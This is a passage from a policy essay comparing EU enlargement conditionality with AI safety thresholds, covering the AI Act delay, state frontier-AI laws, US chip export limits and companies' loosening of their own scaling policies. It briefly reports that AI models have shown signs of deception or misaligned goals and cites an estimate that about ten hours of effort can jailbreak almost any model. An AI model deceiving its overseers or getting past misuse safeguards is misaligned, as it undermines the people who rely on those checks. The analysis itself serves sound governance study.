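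Fixed dates are easier to plan for than a date that depends on a Commission decision, but with fixed dates the rules cannot start earlier if the standards are ready early.

Besides loosening the Act, the omnibus added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lawmakers also gave companies less time to start marking AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

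### Did missing standards make the delay necessary?

The European Commission justified the delay by citing missing standards and guidance, and member states that had been slow to name the authorities and testing bodies the Act relies on. A standard turns a broad legal duty into specific steps. Once the EU has published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law (Data Protection Report, 2026). Without a standard, a company has to guess what a regulator will accept and may have to redo the work later. In the terms of the external incentives model, the rules lacked determinacy, and enforcing them on time would have penalised some companies for guessing wrong.

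The general-purpose rules offer some support for this argument, because they had a code of practice before they began to apply and the EU kept to their enforcement date. But the strictest of them apply to only a handful of developers, while the high-risk rules apply to companies in many industries, which had more reason to lobby together for a delay.

The EU set the condition, but it and its member states were responsible for much of the missing support, so postponing the duty excused their own lateness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the other side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. If the demands are excessive, they will still be excessive in December 2027. Because the new dates no longer depend on the standards, companies would have the same argument for another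 delay if the standards were late again.

Banks welcomed the postponement, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Public complaints from companies that had prepared early are hard to find. These companies may have lost little, since most of their work will still be useful when the rules apply. They may also have been glad of the extra time, or unwilling to criticise a regulator for being too lenient. The scarcity of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how much they lost.

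The prospect of a delay can discourage companies from preparing early. Suppose a company can prepare in good time for 100, or wait and pay 120 in a last-minute rush if the deadline holds. If the EU postpones the deadline by 16 months, the company that waited can pay 100 later, which is worth about 87 today at the yearly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. Waiting is then cheaper if the company thinks a postponement is more than about 60 percent likely. If new standards would also cut the later cost to 80, a 40 percent chance is enough. Missing standards therefore give companies a reason to wait even if they intend to comply, and a first postponement makes a second seem more likely.

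### Procedure, notice and who benefited

The EU has also changed a less prominent compute threshold, which decides whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that a working paper the Commission put out for consultation in 2025 suggested 10²² operations. The final guidelines use 10²³, according to the European Commission. The table compares this change with the others and includes the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Commission has not raised.

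| Revision | Procedure set in advance? | Notice | Did it favour the unprepared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising 10²⁵ (urged, not made) | Yes, but with no schedule or clear trigger | None yet | It would, for models between the old and new lines |
| General-purpose line, 10²² to 10²³ | Partly, through a public consultation | Final text 15 days before the duties applied | Slightly, since the lower figure was only a draft |
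| A developer's update under the code | Yes | The AI Office may learn up to five business days afterwards | It can, if the update loosens a tier |
| High-risk delay | No, it took a new law | Proposal over eight months ahead, final text nine days ahead | Yes |

The high-risk delay left less time between the final text and the deadline than the other change the EU itself has made, although the Commission had proposed it more than eight months ahead. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute" in the words of Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. For most of those eight months, a cautious company had to keep working towards the 2 August deadline in case the talks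 failed, while a company that bet, correctly, on the delay could save its money.

The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers significantly change them. A later start gives companies more time to launch exempt systems. A company that launches a hiring tool in mid-2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid duties that a competitor spent 2025 preparing to meet.

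The 10²⁵ threshold has the opposite problem because the Commission has left it unchanged. This has protected the companies that prepared for it, but has also made the threshold a poorer match for the definition it was meant to represent. Each new model that crosses the threshold without being among the most advanced strengthens the case for raising it, but also means that another developer will have spent money on complying by the time the Commission acts.

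## United States rules: thresholds repealed, rewritten and designed around

The first federal compute threshold for AI models in the United States lasted less than fifteen months. Under an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, a company had to tell the government if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Biden set both figures provisionally and told the Commerce Department to keep them up to date. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

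The repeal changed little for companies, because the order mostly required them to report information. But it showed that a president's signature is enough to end a duty that an earlier president created by executive order. California, New York and Illinois all use the repealed order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their laws, and so does the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress.

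### California's SB 53

The Governor of California (2025) announced the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning crosses the threshold with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶.

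Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before selling anything. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

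California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only recommend changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law but has no schedule for doing so. California's method gives companies more warning, but it also makes it easier for an outdated threshold to stay in force.

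An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

A large developer can materially change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define "material modification" and, like the EU's code, doesn't require the company to list every change.

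The law also gives large developers an incentive to make weaker commitments. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds in that framework. A promise to "consider" halting at a given capability is much harder to break than a promise to halt, so lawyers might advise clients to remove firm commitments.

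There is little sign so far that the law has made frameworks weaker. In Zhu's data, 78 percent of traced changes in the three revisions before the law took effect weakened a commitment, compared with 72 percent in the five revisions afterward. The sample is small, though, and some of the companies had other reasons to revise.

### New York's act before and after the rewrite

The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025 went further than California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models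 trained on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation, which can produce a capable model with far less computation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

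The replacement published by the New York State Senate repeals the original article and drops the ban on unreasonable risk. It uses California's $500 million revenue test, has no separate category for distilled models, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead of ninety days after signing, which would have been March 2026.

The rewrite made the conditions clearer but also less demanding. Hochul had a point about specificity. Developers would have struggled to predict what a court would call an unreasonable risk, and different definitions in two large states would have added work without obviously adding safety. But concern about vagueness doesn't explain the tenfold cut in penalties.

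The new wording narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Under the original act, the theft of a model's weights counted if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the replacement, as in California, unauthorised access to weights counts on its own only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a dangerous model without meeting that part of the definition, as long as nobody had yet been hurt.

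When Hochul signed the act, she announced that she and the legislature had agreed on these changes, and New York made them before the act took effect. Companies had nine months between the final text and the first duties. A firm that had begun preparing for the original terms may have wasted some effort, but it had far more notice than firms in the EU, which published the delay of its high-risk rules nine days before the deadline.

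The act's requirements may change again, this time becoming stricter. The office that administers the act can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. In September 2026 Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Two months later she signed a ban on AI chatbot toys and indicated that more rules would follow (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). This makes penalties more likely, though they remain small for companies of this size.

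### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois brought back the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate such audits of frontier AI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Before passing the bill, lawmakers agreed to allow more time. The X Radio reports that they also clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect proprietary information, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns.

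The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

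This addresses companies judging their own compliance, but the company still writes the framework, as it does under the EU's code. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the framework's current version will treat every unannounced change as the new baseline. Auditors would need to compare versions as well as check the company's conduct.

### One company under three laws

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the new laws effectively cover every major frontier developer, because each law applies where users can access a model. The table shows what the laws require of a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Illinois reporting deadlines come from the engrossed bill.

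| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a framework | From the start | From the start | From 2028 |
| Justify a material change | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Report a critical incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Register with the state | No | Yes, and share the office's costs | Yes, and pay a fee |
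| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company that operates everywhere will tend to follow the strictest version of each duty. Once it has a team that can report an incident within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline makes little difference. A single state can therefore raise the standard for the whole industry, but it can do little to lower it while other states keep theirs.

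The penalties are a weaker source of pressure. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $300 million. The laws also forbid materially false statements about compliance, and an attorney general's public case could hurt a company far more through lost trust than through fines. But a company facing a long and expensive halt under its own framework might find it cheaper to pay the fine, and cheaper still to amend the framework first.

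### Chips built to fit under a limit

US controls on chip exports aim to limit China's access to advanced computing and don't require safeguards on AI models. They are useful here because the government set precise numerical thresholds, companies designed products to comply with them, and the government then changed the thresholds several times.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send a chip to China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made a version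 for China, the A800, with the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence.

A year later the department dropped the connection test, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough to require a licence. It also added limits for less powerful chips, partly based on performance density (the processing score divided by the chip's area). That would stop a company from avoiding the main limit by selling many small, efficient chips instead of one large one. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia to apply it to its data-centre chips immediately.

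Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is the number of trillions multiplied by the bit length, or 148 × 16 = 2,368. Chips of its density needed a licence if they scored 2,400 or more, so the H20 was 1.3 percent below the limit. A second test covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density (score divided by area) of 2.9, so it fell outside that test too.

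But neither test measured memory speed, which strongly affects how quickly a model can produce answers. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes of data per second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for Nvidia's much more powerful H100.

| Date | What the government did | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Set limits on processing and connection speed together | A800 designed to miss the second limit |
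| October 2023 | Dropped the connection test and added density | A800 blocked, H20 designed to fit |
| April 2025 | Told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence | H20 sales to China stopped |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, for 15 percent of sales revenue | H20 allowed again |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way to licences for stronger chips, case by case | H200, with a score of about 15,800, became eligible |

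In April 2025 the government based its new export licence requirement on memory and connection speed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and orders. The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. Within nine months, the government had moved from blocking the H20, which has a score of 2,368, to considering exports of a chip almost seven times as powerful.

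The latest change concerns who uses a chip rather than how fast it is. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule therefore affects data-centre owners who had no part in designing chips to fit the earlier limits.

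### A closed loophole or a broken permission?

One reading is that the government was correcting its own mistakes. It wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, but the 2022 rule did not limit a chip's processing power if its connection was slower. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on the H800, another Nvidia chip with a reduced connection speed. A company that designs a product to fall just outside a security rule should expect the government to look at that product next. On this reading, leaving the limits alone would have damaged the rule's credibility more than changing them.

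On the other reading, chipmakers learned that meeting the threshold did not guarantee lasting permission to sell. The A800 was banned about eleven months after it was announced. If a company spent $1 billion adapting a chip and earned $100 million a month from it, eleven months of sales would barely cover the cost. A company that expects such a short sales period has reason to make the cheapest change it can to an existing chip, keep it as close to the limit as it can, and ship quickly. Buyers have reason to stockpile. Frequent revisions can therefore encourage the behaviour that makes further revisions necessary.

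The first reading fits October 2023 well. The government published a general rule, explained the gap it was closing and added a density test to block the next workaround it anticipated. The reading fits 2025 much less well. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, a 15 percent share of the revenue did not make it safer in August. The government could argue that its strategy had changed, because selling chips to Chinese developers would keep them dependent on American technology. That is a coherent reason for a new policy, but a chipmaker could not have predicted the change from the processing score.

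Nvidia still kept designing chips to fit within the limits, because the Chinese market was so valuable that even temporary permission to sell there could be profitable. Doubt about the government's promise had a clearer effect on how Nvidia complied than on whether it complied.

AI developers have much less reason to design around the states' 10²⁶ threshold than chipmakers have to design around export limits. A chipmaker whose chip is just above an export limit could lose access to an entire market, while a large developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has to publish documents, report incidents and, from 2028, pay an auditor. Few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid those requirements. Companies would be much more tempted to do so if crossing the threshold meant a halt.

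## Which enlargement findings hold for AI

Enlargement research has produced five findings about conditional promises that can be tested against the AI cases. No published study appears to connect the two subjects, so specialists have not checked the comparison made here. The closest work, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), concerns agreements between states and reviews rewards that might persuade them to sign, such as a shared research laboratory or trade in AI products among certified states.

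The table separates frameworks that companies write for themselves from rules that governments set, because a company judges its own compliance only under its own framework.

| Enlargement finding | Companies' own frameworks | Government rules |
|---|---|---|
| A believed promise raises compliance | Does not transfer | Unknown |
| Clear conditions help | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| Near rewards work better than distant ones | Holds in part | Unknown |
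| Inconsistent application costs belief | Holds in part | Unknown |
| Outside alternatives weaken conditions | Holds | Holds in part |

### Belief in the promise

EU candidates did more to meet the EU's conditions when they believed it would admit them. This finding has no direct counterpart for a company with its own framework, because nobody is deciding whether to admit the company. The company can still believe that missing its own target will have consequences, and this belief seems to work in two ways.

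In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak for weapons work. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave managers a reason to insist on it. He thinks the goal worked because missing it would have been embarrassing, and that an ironclad commitment wasn't necessary. At the next level, the prospect of a pause gave the company a reason to conclude that its models had not reached the threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a similar warning from the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing encourages superficial compliance. A candidate country may also be tempted to judge its own compliance favorably, but the Commission assesses whether it has met the conditions.

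Under government rules, a company has to believe that compliance will let it keep selling. Companies had reason to doubt this after June 2026, when, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The department cited national security, although Anthropic had added safeguards. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions. Companies may conclude that safeguards do not protect a release, much as North Macedonia learned that reform did not guarantee accession talks. Nobody has measured whether this has changed what they spend on safety.

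### Clarity and nearness

Even within enlargement, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call determinacy a secondary influence. The best AI evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They scored sixteen companies on eight commitments the Biden administration secured, using thirty yes-or-no indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, and scores ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. The commitments carried no penalties and nobody monitored them.

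Wang and colleagues partly blame vague wording. Two of them scored every company independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, so the companies could easily have disagreed too. But the clearest commitments did not always score best. It is easy to tell whether a company offers a bounty for reporting flaws, and the average on that commitment was only 34 percent, with eight companies scoring zero. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Clarity seems to matter less than whether the company gains from complying. The scores count only what companies disclose, and a company may protect its model weights well without saying how.

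A precise threshold also makes a breach easier to spot. A company that writes its own condition can respond to that clarity by deleting the threshold, which a candidate country can't do. Google DeepMind and xAI both removed figures from their frameworks.

Governments can also make their own rules less clear by changing the timetable. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that companies no longer knew when their main duties would start. This uncertainty lasted until the final law fixed the dates again.

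The enlargement evidence on near rewards is fairly strong. In 2011 the EU told Serbia that its path to membership depended on constructive talks with Kosovo. Serbia complied, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes early experience with the EU's newer, smaller rewards as positive, and later payments to Montenegro support that.

Anthropic's experience is better evidence for setting achievable targets than for setting near ones. Karnofsky describes urgent, focused work towards the ASL-3 safeguards, but little urgency or focus in the work towards ASL-4. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, so the deadline was not especially distant, but staff lacked a believable way to meet it.

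Being close to a threshold can also backfire under a company's own framework, because the company can edit the text, whereas a candidate country close to membership can only comply or wait. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied it, and raised its AI research threshold a week before it next assessed its models. It is unknown whether rewards within close reach would work better under government rules, because none of the AI laws examined here rewards companies for completing individual safety steps.

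### Consistency and outside alternatives

Inconsistent treatment of candidate countries explains less of the EU's loss of credibility on enlargement than one might expect. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that the EU had mostly moved Western Balkan countries toward membership in line with their democratic record. They attribute the loss of credibility to vetoes, public opposition and weaker commitment in Brussels.

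In AI, the effect is visible among people who follow safety closely. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Its reviewers wrote that this "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how customers, investors or rival developers have reacted, and a loss of confidence among those groups might do more to change a company's behaviour.

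The finding about outside alternatives applies best to AI. China and Russia each accounted for only about 5 percent of the Western Balkans' trade in 2016, yet Serbia still used its ties with Russia as leverage over the EU. AI developers face much closer competition. A rival can take customers and the technical lead while Anthropic waits, although it does not offer Anthropic the same reward on easier terms, as Russia might offer Serbia. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have market reasons to follow. The competitor clauses write that reasoning into the frameworks.

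*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model, in which a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. Better safety research would not solve the problem either, because if audits made that research more productive, the laboratories would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, cancelling 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

Companies can't easily escape a government's rules by leaving a market as large as the EU. But governments worry about competition too. Raposo lists "protecting Europe's competitiveness" among the phrases used around the digital omnibus. Outside alternatives can therefore weaken a legal condition by changing what the government requires, even if no company refuses to comply.

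### What a company gains by keeping its word

A company that judges its own compliance still has reasons to keep a promise. Doing so could plausibly earn it trust, committed staff, customers and lighter regulation, but there is little evidence that any of these would make up for the losses from a long halt.

Trust has some value to the companies. Five of the nine in the *AI Safety Index* answered its survey, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that this "shows that they care". But strong disapproval of one revision had little effect on Anthropic's overall assessment. Its grade was C+ both before and after it dropped its general duty to pause, and it still ranked first on safety frameworks, although the report urged it to reverse the change.

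A company can also benefit from a promise before it has to keep it. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses how much Anthropic gained from people who acted on commitments it later abandoned. An employee who joined because of the old policy, for example, had already contributed years of work by the time the company changed it. In enlargement, by contrast, the candidate reforms first and the EU rewards it afterwards.

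Staff can exert pressure from inside a company. Karnofsky expects annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to motivate people even without the threat of a halt. This pressure may be enough to get a security project finished, but managers are unlikely to give themselves bad reviews for deciding to continue training.

Customers often push against safeguards. Some complain when Anthropic's misuse filters block harmless requests, and some ask for exemptions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. That refusal concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance rather than a capability threshold, but the loss of the contract shows that an important customer may punish restraint.

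Lighter regulation is the most valuable reward on the list, and governments may be granting it in advance. On 29 September 2026 the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits and leaves legislation for later. The companies already face no federal law, so their incentive to comply depends on whether they expect Congress to act if they don't. A strong promise can also invite regulation. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum standard for future laws, and California now penalises large developers that break their own frameworks.

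These rewards have to outweigh the losses from a halt. A company can also rewrite its published rule instead of halting or breaking it. Suppose it would lose 20 by halting, 30 in trust by openly breaking the rule, and 10 by rewriting the rule beforehand. The company will rewrite the rule, though it would have halted if rewriting were impossible. A voluntary threshold can therefore make a company halt only if it would lose less by halting than by changing the threshold, however much it would lose from a breach.

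### The EU asks for more, companies promise less

After 2004 the EU mostly raised its conditions for membership, and it now keeps applying some of them after countries join. Bakó writes in *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality* that members' funding now depends on the rule of law, so joining no longer guarantees the main financial benefits. Candidates have to do more for a less certain reward, which makes the EU's promise less credible.

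Company frameworks have mostly moved the other way. In Zhu's data, weakening changes outnumber strengthening ones in nine of twelve revisions. That share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out, so no single company is responsible for the pattern. A company that loosens its own conditions gives outsiders less reason to believe that it will stop.

Because of this difference, Serbia is a closer match for AI developers than North Macedonia. North Macedonia did what the EU asked and did not get the reward, but no AI developer is in that position under its own framework. Serbia kept receiving interim rewards without reforming and had little reason to expect a penalty. The EU could later restore some of the threat of a penalty by withholding money, because it was a separate party, whereas a company has to restore a threat against itself.

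Loosening does less damage if nobody believed the original threat. Karnofsky says he does not expect any frontier company to pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If everyone had shared that view, Anthropic would have lost little by dropping its pledge, and could have gained credibility by making a smaller promise and keeping it. But some people did believe it. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's essay says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 also suggests that a threshold can cause at least a short halt, although a security incident also contributed.

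Governments have both tightened and loosened their conditions. The White House's July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than the best in the industry. For the companies that signed in September, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which extended them to firms well behind the frontier. The EU loosened its conditions by postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

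Regulators resemble the EU when it sets conditions for membership, because they are separate from the companies they regulate and can impose penalties. But delaying membership hurts the candidate, which waits longer for its reward, while delaying a regulatory duty hurts companies that prepared early, which lose out to those that did not. Both kinds of delay give onlookers a reason to wait before complying next time.

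### The argument that revision is a duty

The best argument for changing a threshold is that developers wrote the early ones without knowing enough to set them well, and that keeping a bad one wastes effort or gives false comfort. By this reasoning, a responsible company should revise a bad threshold.

The claim of ignorance has good support. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) observed that companies had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and had marked most of them as early or preliminary. He defended this, arguing that thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving. He proposed six thresholds of his own and warned that further analysis might undermine any of them.

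Anthropic may have learned a great deal about testing since 2023, but some people had foreseen the problem with its security goal. Karnofsky writes in his 2026 essay that he already doubted a company could protect its model weights from capable states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought agreement on what was desirable would be a good start. The critic who commented on his essay says he told Anthropic employees that the goal was unachievable, and that he expected the company to change its security thresholds before it had to meet them.

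The premise about bad thresholds is also partly right. Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems, and may have drawn attention away from many smaller security improvements. He also estimates that about ten hours of effort can still jailbreak essentially any model, though he says he spent only about five hours on the question. If he is right, meeting a misuse standard could give a company false comfort, because its safeguards might still barely slow down a serious attacker.

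As that example shows, a bad threshold can be too lenient as well as too strict, so a duty to correct mistakes does not imply a duty to loosen thresholds. The argument also leaves out the loss of trust. A slightly better rule may not be worth adopting if people stop believing that the company will follow any rule.

Correcting a threshold is also different from changing what happens when a model crosses it. In his 2024 paper, Karnofsky expected developers to keep refining the list of dangerous capabilities, but he still described the commitment as one to delay a model if necessary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed most of the commitment to delay. Not knowing where to put a threshold can't by itself justify that change, so the company also had to argue that pausing unilaterally would do little good.

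### Signs of learning and signs of convenience

Outsiders can't see the motives of whoever sets a threshold, but they can check when it changed, in which direction, who made the decision and whether the reasons were public beforehand. The table lists these signs for six revisions.

| Revision | Timing | Effect on the condition | Who decided | Reasons public beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU benchmarks on courts and rights, 2012 | After problems in new members | More demanding | The EU, which did not have to meet them | Yes, from monitoring Bulgaria and Romania |
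| US chip limits, October 2023 | After Nvidia designed a chip to fit the old limits | More demanding | The government | Partly, since the gap was visible |
| Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders, May 2025 | The month the standard first applied | Less demanding | The company | No |
| DeepMind's removal of "2x", September 2025 | No clear trigger | Less demanding | The company | No |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Two weeks after a difficult judgment about a threshold | Mostly less demanding | The company | In part |
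| EU delay of high-risk rules, July 2026 | Days before the duties began | Less demanding | Lawmakers, partly responsible for the missing support | Yes, for eight months |

The EU's benchmarks and the October 2023 chip limits look most like the result of learning. Anthropic's security change and DeepMind's missing figure seem to owe more to convenience, although either may still have been the right decision. The other two cases seem to involve both.

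Suppose an observer initially thinks that learning and convenience are equally likely motives for revising a safety commitment. Suppose also that half of the revisions made for learning loosen a condition, compared with 90 percent of those made for convenience. Seeing a revision loosen a condition would then lower the observer's estimated chance that learning was the motive from 50 to about 36 percent.

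Suppose the change comes just before the condition would have taken effect, which happens in 20 percent of learning cases and 60 percent of convenience cases. The chance of learning falls to about 16 percent. If the setter also published its reasons a year earlier, which happens in 40 percent of learning cases and 10 percent of convenience cases, the chance rises back to about 43 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the signs are independent and that each revision has a single motive. It still shows why suspicious timing need not settle whether the motive was learning or convenience when the reasons were public well in advance.

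The direction of a threshold change is the least reliable sign of a commitment's credibility, because if the first frameworks were too ambitious, honest corrections would mostly loosen them. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design in 2023 if he had known how strongly people would resist later changes.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky argues that these policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wants it to be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", and thinks people should judge a revision on its merits without assuming that loosening a policy is dishonourable.

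He also answers the objection about timing. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and thinks a last-minute rewrite would send a worse signal to other companies. He says the old requirements were already distorting daily work, and that staff could not sensibly follow both an achievable plan and an unachievable one.

A senior adviser on Anthropic's policy had long argued for a different one, which is evidence against a sudden retreat. But private reasons do little for credibility when people rely on the public text. Outsiders had no way to know about his campaign, and the version that Anthropic published three months after it began still described the policy as a public commitment.

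METR's original 2023 explanation of such policies included an exception that allowed a company to continue if others were rushing ahead. The company first had to exhaust other ways to prevent the danger, and it had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy without making that declaration. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic's models did not yet pose a high risk, and that invoking the exception would probably have alarmed nobody while teaching other companies that they could scrap inconvenient commitments. He may be right, but the rewrite also let Anthropic avoid an admission that the exception would have required.

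A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Karnofsky had helped promote if-then commitments. That makes his change of view notable but does not refute it, since someone who designed a policy and then worked under it may be well placed to see its flaws. However, he had also joined the company that stood to benefit from fixing those flaws in this way, which is a good reason to want someone else to make the final decision.

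### Honouring thresholds retroactively

One proposal is to make if-then commitments retroactive, so that companies don't decide based on what is convenient now. Companies would ask what thresholds a careful person would have written several years ago, and act as if they had adopted them then. For example, someone in 2020 might have called for a pause once models showed signs of deception or misaligned goals. Models have since shown such signs, so companies would pause until safety researchers agreed on the necessary safeguards and the companies had put them in place.

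People get used to danger gradually, so a developer that moves its threshold a little with each new model may end up accepting something it would once have refused. Comparing the current threshold with an earlier one shows how far it has moved in total. The proposal also calls for caution whenever a system looks potentially dangerous, so a developer can't use uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the threshold as an excuse.

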